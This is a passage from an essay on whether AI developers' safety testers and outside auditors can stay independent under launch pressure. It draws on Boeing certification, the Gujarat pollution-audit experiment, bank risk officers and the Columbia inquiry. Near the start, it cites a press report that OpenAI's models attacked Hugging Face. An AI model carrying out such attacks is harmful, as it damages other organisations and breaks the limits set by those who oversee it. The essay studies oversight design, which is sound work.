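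The timing strengthened the case for outside scrutiny. As Duball recounts, the New York Times had just reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models attacked Hugging Face. According to company emails that the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing. These are press reports of internal messages, but they describe what advocates of outside checks worry about, which is that managers under time pressure will carry on after employees raise a concern.

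The September accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table below contains questions that the press accounts of the agreement don't answer.

| Date | Commitment | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Can the team delay a release, and who sets its pay? |
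| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What may the auditor see, and who reads the findings? |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How strict will the controls be? |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Who judges whether the standards are high enough? |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, who would check whether the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the directors find a breach? |

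The January board meeting is only a target. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim" to hold it. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor who starts in the spring.

Some signatories may need to add little. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board safety committees. The accord could make more difference at a company such as xAI, whose published 2025 policy did not assign the release decision to anyone.

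### Who picks and pays the auditor

The companies agreed to "hire" an auditor, which suggests that each will choose and pay its own. The press accounts mention no rule on who approves the choice, how long the auditor serves or who can end the contract. An auditor hired this way faces a role conflict much like the testing lead's, because the client wants a clean report and also decides whether to renew the contract.

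Unlike an employee, an auditor can have other clients, and a reputation for strictness may help it win them. But only six companies signed the accord, so an auditor that worked equally for three of them would depend on each for a third of its income from this work and could hardly afford to lose one. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more accurately when the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them.

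Several arrangements could make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit. The companies could pay fixed fees into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Another precedent is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. Meta finances the board through a trust, so it can't withhold a fee after a ruling it dislikes, but the board will eventually need more money from Meta. Two days after the companies signed the accord, the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) called for independent oversight to be designed carefully.

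Better rules on pay would make an audit more honest but would not let the auditor block a release. None of the published commitments requires a company to hold back a model until the audit is complete. The testing lead's employer could launch a model in January and receive a damning audit in March without breaking any commitment that has a deadline.

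## Whether conflicting pressures change what safety staff report

Even an honest outside auditor may reach the wrong conclusion if pressure has changed the records they rely on. The testing lead in the invented example could respond to her launch week in several ways, some of them very hard for an auditor to notice.

| Response | What the testing lead might do | Where an outsider might see it |
|---|---|---|
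| Soften a finding | Report that the model is below the threshold and move the biologists' results to an appendix | Differences between the first draft and the final report |
| Choose easier tests | Repeat the automated tests on the new version and drop the trial with biologists | Differences between the test plan and the tests her team ran |
| Bargain | Accept the launch date in exchange for a stronger filter a month later | A written condition, and whether the company met it |
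| Raise only what she can win | Ask for a fix that takes a day and leave out one that takes a month | Private notes, or an anonymous survey |
| Stay silent | Say nothing about a worry that nobody asked her to test | An anonymous survey, or an incident after the launch |

Some of these responses can be sensible. A tester with five days has to leave something out, and a compromise that secures a stronger filter may do more for safety than an objection that her managers ignore. She may also exaggerate a danger because she expects them to discount whatever she writes. The people who decide on the release need to know what she left out and why.

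### What ethics staff told interviewers

The closest research on AI companies consists of interviews from 2019 to 2023 with people who worked on "responsible AI", mostly on fairness, privacy and similar harms. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Many said that colleagues could treat the subject as taboo, and the researchers describe "important but often unvoiced concerns" that companies dismissed. Eleven did this work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and some volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. At a workshop on the early results, several groups asked for the power to veto AI systems without being overruled.

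*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who had worked on responsible AI, and about 40 hours spent at talks and other events. Interviewees mostly described colleagues who were friendly but had no time, because managers had already set a launch date. One said that being "very loud" about slowing a product down was risky. Another, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to be the one who found a problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it.

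Some of these employees changed how they described a problem. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This may well persuade them, but a manager who hears only about product quality may not realise that the fault could harm someone. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by limiting it, but he never saw evidence that strong.

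Managers can also assume that there are no problems because they hear of none. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely came up there. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

*It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023) provides the best evidence that people choose easier questions. Varanasi and Goyal interviewed 23 people at 10 organisations, recruited through an agency, between April and June 2022. Eighteen were comfortable discussing established concerns such as privacy and security. Teams tended to put off concerns that were unfamiliar or had no standard measure. Two interviewees proposed ways to explain a model's behaviour, but their teammates preferred to work on accuracy, which was easier and cheaper. Another team, building a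 model for street lighting, wanted to prioritise areas with high crime. The client objected that vandals would only break the lights again, and the team eventually stopped asking for this.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports that some AI ethics staff narrowed their requests in advance because they expected product teams, which made the final decision, to refuse. The paper draws on interviews held between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. One manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work started if there was no legal risk to justify it and it would clearly hurt the product. Another interviewee concentrated on fixes that a team could still apply at the end of development, because teams rarely thought about ethics earlier.

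One ethics team also bargained with a product team before the launch of a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere. The interviewee who described the dispute summed up the instructions for a high-priority launch as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The interviewee's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

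Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. At several companies, staff had known before release about faults that later dominated the news. This suggests that pressure often affects what a company does about a finding without changing the finding itself. But some product teams also hindered measurement by withholding access to a version that matched what customers would use, and in one case the only way to audit a product properly was to write programs that collected its outputs from outside.

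These studies show that many ethics staff felt pressure and adapted to it, but not how often a report came out differently as a result, because the researchers relied on what people told them and did not compare drafts, test plans or results. The samples may also be unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people with the worst experiences may have been among those who refused, or people with a grievance may have been more eager to talk.

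Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the people who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Safety frameworks now require certain tests and written reports of the results, so testers can't easily stay silent about them. But a bad result can delay a company's most valuable product, and testers can still soften their wording or choose a weaker test.

The available evidence is testimony from individuals. Holden Karnofsky's account of pressure at Anthropic not to declare a threshold crossed is consistent with the interviews, and he too does not say that it led to an unreasonable assessment. Other staff speak bluntly. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.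 His candour is evidence against a general rule of silence at Anthropic, but no launch date depended on either statement, and a tester may find it harder to speak frankly about an imminent release.

### The Boeing employees who certify aircraft

Aviation is a better-documented case. Some employees of the aircraft maker Boeing certify its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which lacks the staff to review new designs fully itself (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Their job involves interrole conflict because Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to judge its aircraft as the FAA would.

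The FAA delegated more and more certification work to Boeing while the company was developing the 737 MAX. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. A 2019 review found that the FAA office overseeing about 1,500 certification staff had 24 engineers. Two of the new aircraft had crashed by then, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

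In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its certification staff. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 people took part, and 39% of those who responded (roughly 200 people) believed they had experienced undue pressure. About 160 of them (80%) had encountered more than one such situation. In their comments, staff mentioned high workloads, schedule pressure, and confusion about representing the FAA while also serving as Boeing's own experts.

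Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of surveyed staff understood how to report undue pressure. The figure suggests low role ambiguity about that procedure, but it doesn't address the concern about role conflict.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and severely criticized both Boeing and the FAA, but the survey figures come from Boeing's own presentation. The main weakness of the figures is that they record what staff perceived and don't count the approvals that pressure changed.

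The system implicated in the crashes could push the aircraft's nose down. In June 2016, Boeing engineers asked how false sensor data would affect it and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or failed to address them properly. Boeing employees later approved the final design, although a redesign had made it significantly riskier, according to investigations that Aviación al Día (2021) summarises. The House Transportation Committee also found that the chief project engineer had approved the system without fully understanding it. Some people at Boeing therefore did speak up, and ignorance contributed to at least one senior approval. The survey cannot establish how much pressure contributed.

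The FAA addressed undue pressure on staff after the crashes. A letter from Senator Cantwell's office (August 2020) described $1.25 million in proposed penalties, partly for alleged undue pressure on certification staff in South Carolina. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million over violations that included undue pressure.

That year the FAA also interviewed 32 of about 1,400 people involved in certification at Boeing, and 11 voiced concerns, Aviación al Día reports. That is about a third, similar to the 2016 result. The interviews are weak evidence about whether things had improved, because even if the FAA had picked the 32 at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 20% to 52%. Boeing said it had reminded managers to respect the unit's independence and that it supported a further survey.

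### What the expert panel found, and what changed

In 2020 Congress required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety management. The panel's February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel concluded that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by changing who managed the certification staff, but that retaliation remained possible, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. It judged that the risk of retaliation affected the staff's ability to do the work the FAA delegates to them effectively. Interviewees also doubted that Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation.

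Some Boeing employees told the FAA-appointed panel that they had not received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Contractors who did certification work felt that their standing depended on positive reports. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) adds that managers treated some certification staff differently and sometimes reassigned them.

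The contractors' testimony comes closest to evidence of altered findings, because it describes a direct reward for favourable ones. But ArcaMax also reports that Boeing and the FAA had overruled findings by certification staff, so fear must not have stopped all staff from recording conclusions that someone above them did not want.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The head of the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce an action plan instead of the six months the panel had suggested. In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a speaker welcomed the shorter deadline but said interference was still occurring.

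Certification staff now have more ways to raise a concern. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* describes annual surveys, direct links to the FAA, and the advisers the FAA must assign to these staff under the 2020 law. Boeing did not release the full survey results, so outsiders can't tell whether the 39% has fallen.

A later case suggests that the pressure had not ended. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Because the pressure came after this finding, a change of mind would have been relatively easy to trace.

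Boeing's certification staff apply a published standard, can call a regulator, and have a role recognised in federal law. A tester at an AI developer usually has a looser standard and no comparable regulator to turn to, so the same pressure might have more effect on her report. That effect would also be harder to detect, because reasonable experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

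### Internal auditors

Internal auditors face a similar conflict, because they assess the work of managers who may influence their pay and careers. Ahmad and Taylor (2009), in *Commitment to independence by internal auditors*, surveyed 101 internal auditors at large listed companies in Malaysia. Auditors who reported more role conflict or role ambiguity were less committed to independence. For ambiguity, the link was strongest with uncertainty about their authority and about time pressure, and for conflict, with clashes between their own values and what management or the profession expected.

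This study is useful evidence that role conflict can affect an attitude checkers need, commitment to independence. But an auditor who scores low on that commitment may write the same report as one who scores high. Like most studies that use role-conflict questionnaires, it was also a single survey, so it can't establish that the conflict came first.

*The Politics of Internal Auditing* (Miller and Rittenberg, 2015) surveyed heads of internal audit in North America. About 55% said that someone had directed them to omit or change an important finding at least once, and 49% said that someone had directed them not to audit a high-risk area. The requested acts correspond closely to softening a finding and choosing an easier test. The figures show how many audit heads received such requests, not how many complied.

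In an experiment reported in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010), 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a hypothetical case. Auditors who expected to report to the board's audit committee gave lower assessments than those who expected to report to management. They also saw more personal danger in reporting a high risk to the committee. One plausible reason is that executives resent an auditor who alarms the directors.

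This is the most direct evidence here that people change an assessment because of who will read it. It also complicates the advice to send bad news straight to the board, since the auditors became more cautious with the more independent audience. But the case was hypothetical, with no real fraud or career at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller in practice.

### What data from AI developers would show

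Perceived pressure is well documented at Boeing and among ethics staff at technology companies. There is much less good evidence that this pressure changes findings, and none of it comes from AI developers. Such evidence is scarce because a successfully softened report looks like an ordinary one. To detect the change, researchers would need records from before the report was softened, or a comparison with people who were not under pressure.

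AI developers already hold some records that could help show whether conflicting pressures change what safety staff report. A company could save each test plan before testing starts and later list which tests its staff dropped, who dropped them and why. It could also keep every draft of a risk assessment. If conclusions became milder after a product manager commented but not after a technical colleague did, that would suggest pressure. A single change would prove little, since the product manager might have spotted a mistake.

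Results near a threshold could also be informative. If ten models scored close to a threshold and each was equally likely to land on either side, at least nine would land below it only about 1% of the time. Such a pattern would justify a closer look but not an accusation, because abilities rise from one model to the next and several of a developer's models may approach a threshold before one crosses it. Collecting ten close results may also take years.

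An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could give testers the same ambiguous results and tell half of them, chosen at random, that a launch was due on Thursday. If 30% of the testers told about the deadline judged that the model had crossed the threshold, compared with 50% of the others, the deadline would be the likely cause of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the study would need about 93 testers in each group. Few developers are likely to have that many qualified people, so several would have to take part.

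Anonymous surveys are the cheapest option, and Boeing's 2016 survey suggests how to improve them. Besides asking whether staff felt pressure, a developer could ask whether they had changed a conclusion, dropped a test or kept a concern to themselves in the past year, and whether they would sign the last report again. Publishing the answers every year would let outsiders see a trend. Testers in a small team might fear that their manager would recognise their answers, so an outside body would need to run the survey and combine results from several teams.

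Outside evaluators who work inside the companies, as some now do at Anthropic and OpenAI, could collect much of this evidence. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for this approach. The evaluators would need access to test plans, drafts and the comments on them, as well as to the models. Testers who know that outsiders will read their drafts may start to settle disagreements in conversation, so the evaluators would also need to interview them without their managers present.

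## Whether independence makes a safety check work better

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on independence at an AI developer. The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors and then checked the auditors' readings. Bank risk managers have jobs closer to those of safety staff, but the studies of them are weaker, because a cautious bank may both hire a strong risk manager and take fewer risks. The investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia covered one engineering organisation in detail, without a comparison.

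### The pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The system already had safeguards that looked strict, as *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

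Hardly anyone trusted the results. A factory could reportedly buy a report for $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take samples and have a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors presumably didn't take any.

With the regulator's agreement, the researchers tested a different system for two years. From 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose about half to follow new rules. Each chosen factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered proper sampling and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings at the same spots, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half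 of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked factories still under the old rules and found that the auditors' reports were often wrong. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 7% of these factories above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

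Under the new rules, that share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Some false reporting continued. For smoke particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of factories.

Nine audit firms in the first year, and 15 in the second, worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pollutant within the limit at factories under the new rules. The firms' auditors presumably had the same training and the same consciences wherever they worked, so the difference was not only due to better auditors joining the new system. Of the experiment's results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that hiring people of good character solves role conflict.

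About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules were also polluting less. Their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old rules, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of factories within the limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters.

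The regulator's use of penalties explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over. An honest report therefore posed a serious risk only to factories far over the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they cannot separate the effect of independence from the effects of re-checking and better pay. They argue that each part depended on the others. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with re-checks. If auditors had been assigned but not re-checked, a factory could have paid privately for a favourable report. At the old market price, an honest auditor could not have afforded to do the work.

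Two further results suggest that independence was not the only thing that made the audits more accurate. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, although another change at the same time could have caused this. There is also tentative evidence that auditors working under the old rules, who still depended on the factory for their fee, became more accurate after a recent re-check of one of their clients.

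An AI company that changes only who appoints its auditor would copy a quarter of the reform. It could copy the rest too, with some difficulty.

| Part of the Gujarat reform | A possible version for AI models | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body assigns an auditor to each developer | Few auditors have the skills, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems |
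| A flat fee from a central fund | Developers pay into the fund, which pays the auditors | Somebody has to judge what months of expert work should cost |
| Surprise re-checks of a fifth of the readings | A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests | The team needs the same version of the model and the same test equipment |
| A bonus for accuracy | Auditors earn more when the second team gets the same results | Both teams may agree because both missed the danger |

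Re-checks would have to work differently for AI models because there are so few models. If an auditor in Gujarat invented the figures for ten visits, there was about an 89% chance that a re-check would cover at least one of those visits. An AI auditor might examine two models a year. If the second team re-checked one model in five, there would be only a 36% chance that it covered at least one of the two, so it would do better to repeat some of the tests on every model.

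Re-checking by a second team could work well for automated tests, because a developer can keep a saved version of a model unchanged for as long as the team needs, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. Judgement is harder to re-check. A second team could reproduce the testing lead's automated scores and still disagree with her about how much weight to give the two biologists' results, and no laboratory could determine who was right.

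Duflo and colleagues also suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client. AI auditing is probably such a case. But the longer auditors stay, the more they may come to sympathise with the people whose work they check.

The biggest difference is that the regulator in Gujarat could close a factory or cut off its utilities, while AI developers face no comparable routine penalty for a bad test result. More honest reports would still help directors and the public, but the experiment gives no reason to expect honesty alone to change what a developer releases.

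### Strong risk managers and bank losses

Bank risk managers, like safety staff at AI developers, work for the company whose risks they judge. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether US banks that gave these managers more influence did better in the financial crisis. They studied the parent companies of 72 large listed banks, which together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system.

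The researchers scored each bank every year on six features. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer holds executive rank, whether the officer is among the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee has an independent director who has worked in banking or finance, and whether that committee meets more often than average. The researchers then combined the six into one index, using a standard statistical method that gives most weight to features that tend to occur together.

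They compared the index with what they call tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. The typical figure was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. These banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year. This modest but useful reduction would turn a typical 4.7% fall into one of 4.1% to 4.4%.

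The index does not measure independence very directly. None of its six features covers whom the risk officer reports to, who controls the officer's budget or who can dismiss the officer. The index mostly captures the officer's standing among executives and the attention that directors pay to risk. Some of the pay figures are estimates, because US companies had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of cases. For the rest, the researchers assumed pay just below the fifth-highest. They argue that this makes a link harder to find, since the true pay was probably lower.

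Researchers also disagree about which features matter. Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026), in *Bank Governance*, describe the risk officer's relative pay as the dominant feature and conclude that power inside the organisation matters more than simply having a risk officer. When Ellul and Yerramilli split their index into parts, the results were more mixed. Higher pay for the risk officer before the crisis was associated with higher profits during it, while fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns were associated mainly with more active and experienced board committees. Neither part reproduced all the results of the full index.

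### Whether prudent banks choose strong risk managers

A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so banks with strong officers could lose less even if the officers had no effect. Suppose that half of all banks are cautious and lose 4% on bad days, while the other half are bold and lose 6%, whatever their risk officers do. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the bold ones have strong risk officers, banks with strong officers will lose 4.4% on average and the rest 5.6%. A researcher might wrongly credit the officers with the whole difference.

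Selection could also make risk officers look less useful than they are, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a strong risk officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of both patterns after Russia's 1998 financial crisis, which caused heavy losses at some banks. If banks strengthened risk management whenever they saw a need for it, the worst-hit banks should have strengthened it most. But their scores stayed lower than those of other banks in later years and rose no faster. This fits the idea that some banks have a bolder culture and keep it, which is the pattern that would make the objection serious.

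The researchers then tried to remove the effect of culture by comparing each bank with itself over time. When a bank's score rose, its tail risk tended to be lower the following year. This method controls for any trait of the bank that stays constant, but not for a change in its attitude to risk, such as when a new board appoints a strong risk officer and orders the traders to cut back in the same month.

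To address that problem, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later score from the changes that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000. Risk management became stronger across the industry in those years, but more so in some size groups than in others. The changes at other banks should not reflect a change in the bank's own attitude to risk. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk. The method works only if the changes at similar banks had no other connection with the bank's later risk. That is debatable, because a 1999 law had just opened new lines of business to banks, and large and small banks may have responded differently. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result.

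Such links can also be fragile. In their early results, banks with strong risk management seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. But the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many of these securities.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom a bank's risk officer reports to, which Ellul and Yerramilli's index leaves out. They expected a chief executive who pursues growth to clash with a risk officer who has to restrain it. They found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits between July 2007 and December 2008, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief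 executive did worse than other banks.

Supporters of a separate safety function would hope for this result, but it depends on very few banks. Of the 85 banks that disclosed enough detail, seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, six had one who reported to the chief executive, and 72 had neither arrangement. If one of the seven had returned 70 percentage points less, the group's average return would have fallen by ten points.

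Aebi and colleagues also do less than Ellul and Yerramilli to address the possibility that prudent banks choose this arrangement. A board that insists on hearing from the risk officer directly may be more careful about everything else too. Aebi and colleagues measured governance in 2006, before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused it. They also allowed for bank size, capital and earlier returns. But unlike Ellul and Yerramilli, they made no comparison with similar banks, and they say they could find no valid way to correct for hidden differences.

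An experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose suggests a different conclusion. Internal auditors became more cautious when they expected to report to the board's audit committee. Both results could be right, because a direct reporting line may give a risk officer more power when there is trouble to report but also make the officer more careful about reporting it.

Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between strong risk management and share returns in normal years, which makes a safety budget harder to defend. An AI developer with a powerful safety function would probably see the delays every quarter and might never see the disaster it avoided.

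AI developers also lack much of what made the bank studies possible. Banks have decades of records on loans that went bad, share prices that respond daily to risk, and supervisors who can ask a risk officer hard questions. A bank's shareholders bear a large part of its losses, so a risk officer who protects only the company still prevents some of the harm. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall outside the company, so a senior, well-paid head of safety could protect the company well and still allow too much harm to others.

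### The Columbia investigation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) also examined how NASA made decisions. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, an earlier commission had criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts had left safety staff short of people, independence and authority. CAIB expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but instead found overconfident managers and engineers who followed layers of regulations and lost sight of the fundamentals of safety.

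The shuttle programme funded the NASA safety staff who checked its work. Its managers had a launch schedule to keep and could influence how much checking the safety staff were able to do. NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, Warwick reported for the aviation news site FlightGlobal. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

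The recommended remedy, as published on Spaceflight Now, was an independent technical authority. It would set the technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would run the systems for reporting hazards, carry out its own risk analysis, and separately verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which matters because a programme that can call a problem normal no longer has to investigate it. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

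CAIB's executive summary, also on Spaceflight Now, calls for a separate safety organisation in addition to the independent technical authority. The technical authority would judge the engineering, while the safety organisation would have authority over safety oversight at every level and check that people were doing the safety work. The summary also calls for a culture in which the agency learns from its mistakes.

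NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority and resumed shuttle flights in July 2005. It flew 22 missions from then until it retired the shuttle in 2011, without losing another crew. This record is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 flights safely even if nothing had improved. It had also changed the fuel tank and how it inspected the shuttle for damage.

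The investigation has a further weakness as evidence about independence. NASA's safety staff were not only dependent but also short of people and money, and the investigators could not observe how dependent but well-funded staff would have performed. They also did not compare the shuttle with programmes that had similar arrangements and no accident. Their reasoning is persuasive mainly because it explains how dependence could weaken a safety check, since the same managers controlled the launch date, the safety budget and how warning signs were interpreted.

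An AI developer could copy several of these powers. It could let one body outside its research and product teams decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and require that body's consent for any exception to the safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, already has some of this authority but no published protection from dismissal.

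The funding is harder to copy. NASA headquarters stood above the shuttle programme and had other programmes to run, so it could fund the technical authority. At an AI developer, the chief executive controls both the safety budget and the product that earns most of the revenue. The nearest equivalent would be a safety budget set by the board of directors or funded by a body such as OpenAI's foundation. The shuttle also had detailed specifications, so engineers could tell when someone was asking for an exception. Safety frameworks are much looser, and a company may be able to stretch a phrase such as "sufficient safeguards" without asking for one.

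### Independence and influence

A check can be independent of management without reducing risk. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the financial crisis than other banks, and did worse in some of the study's calculations. Becht and colleagues cite an international study with a similar result. They argue that independent directors answered to shareholders, who can profit from a gamble that is bad for society as a whole.

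In their example, a bank has assets of $30 and debts of $30. It spends $10 on a project that has a 10% chance of returning $80 and otherwise returns nothing. If the project succeeds, the bank has $100, pays its creditors and leaves $70 for the shareholders. If it fails, the creditors lose $10. On average, the shareholders gain $7 and the creditors lose $9, so the project loses $2 overall. A director completely independent of the bank's managers and completely loyal to its shareholders would vote for it.

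This is a problem for any plan that relies on the board to protect safety staff, because directors may want a launch even more than managers do. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's foundation are attempts to give some overseers a different loyalty. The bank evidence suggests that whom overseers are loyal to could matter at least as much as their distance from management.

Overseers also need to understand what they oversee, though expertise alone is not enough. Becht and colleagues describe German state-owned banks that had political appointees with little financial expertise on their supervisory boards and lost three times as much as private banks in 2007 and 2008. But in the United States, banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the crisis, perhaps because those directors understood the risks and favored taking them.

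Someone who checks a company's work from a distance may also have little influence over the people who do it. The Gujarat auditors didn't need influence, because their job was done once they reported their readings to the regulator. A risk officer or safety head usually has no regulator to turn to and has to persuade colleagues. If independence deprived them of the knowledge and goodwill that come from working inside the team, their reports might be more honest, but fewer people might act on them.

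The bank studies give some reason to think that a company can give a risk officer both independence and a part in management's decisions. Ellul and Yerramilli's index combines the officer's rank within management with scrutiny from the board, and the combination explained more than either part did alone. Aebi and colleagues found no clear benefit from giving the officer a seat on the executive board, but an apparent one from a direct line to the directors. Rank may get the officer into the meetings where executives make decisions, while the direct line lets the officer appeal to the directors if the executives disagree. But neither team measured how much colleagues told the officer in private, which is where independence would be most likely to do harm.

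Influence does little good if the company can remove the person who has it, as some bank failures illustrate. Becht and colleagues recount that Lehman Brothers removed its chief risk officer in 2007, reportedly for opposing the risks that management was taking, and went bankrupt the next year. A parliamentary inquiry heard a similar allegation about HBOS, a British bank that failed. This evidence is one-sided, since investigators rarely ask how many healthy banks also removed their risk officers.

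A developer could reduce the conflict between independence and influence by dividing the work. Repeating a test takes much less inside knowledge than choosing it or interpreting an odd result. The testing lead could work beside the training team from the first month. A second team, with a separate budget and a different boss, could repeat a random share of her tests and send the results directly to whoever decides on release. She would keep her colleagues' confidence, and anyone who pressed her to soften a number would know that someone else might measure it again.

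## Whether staff with the power to stop work use it

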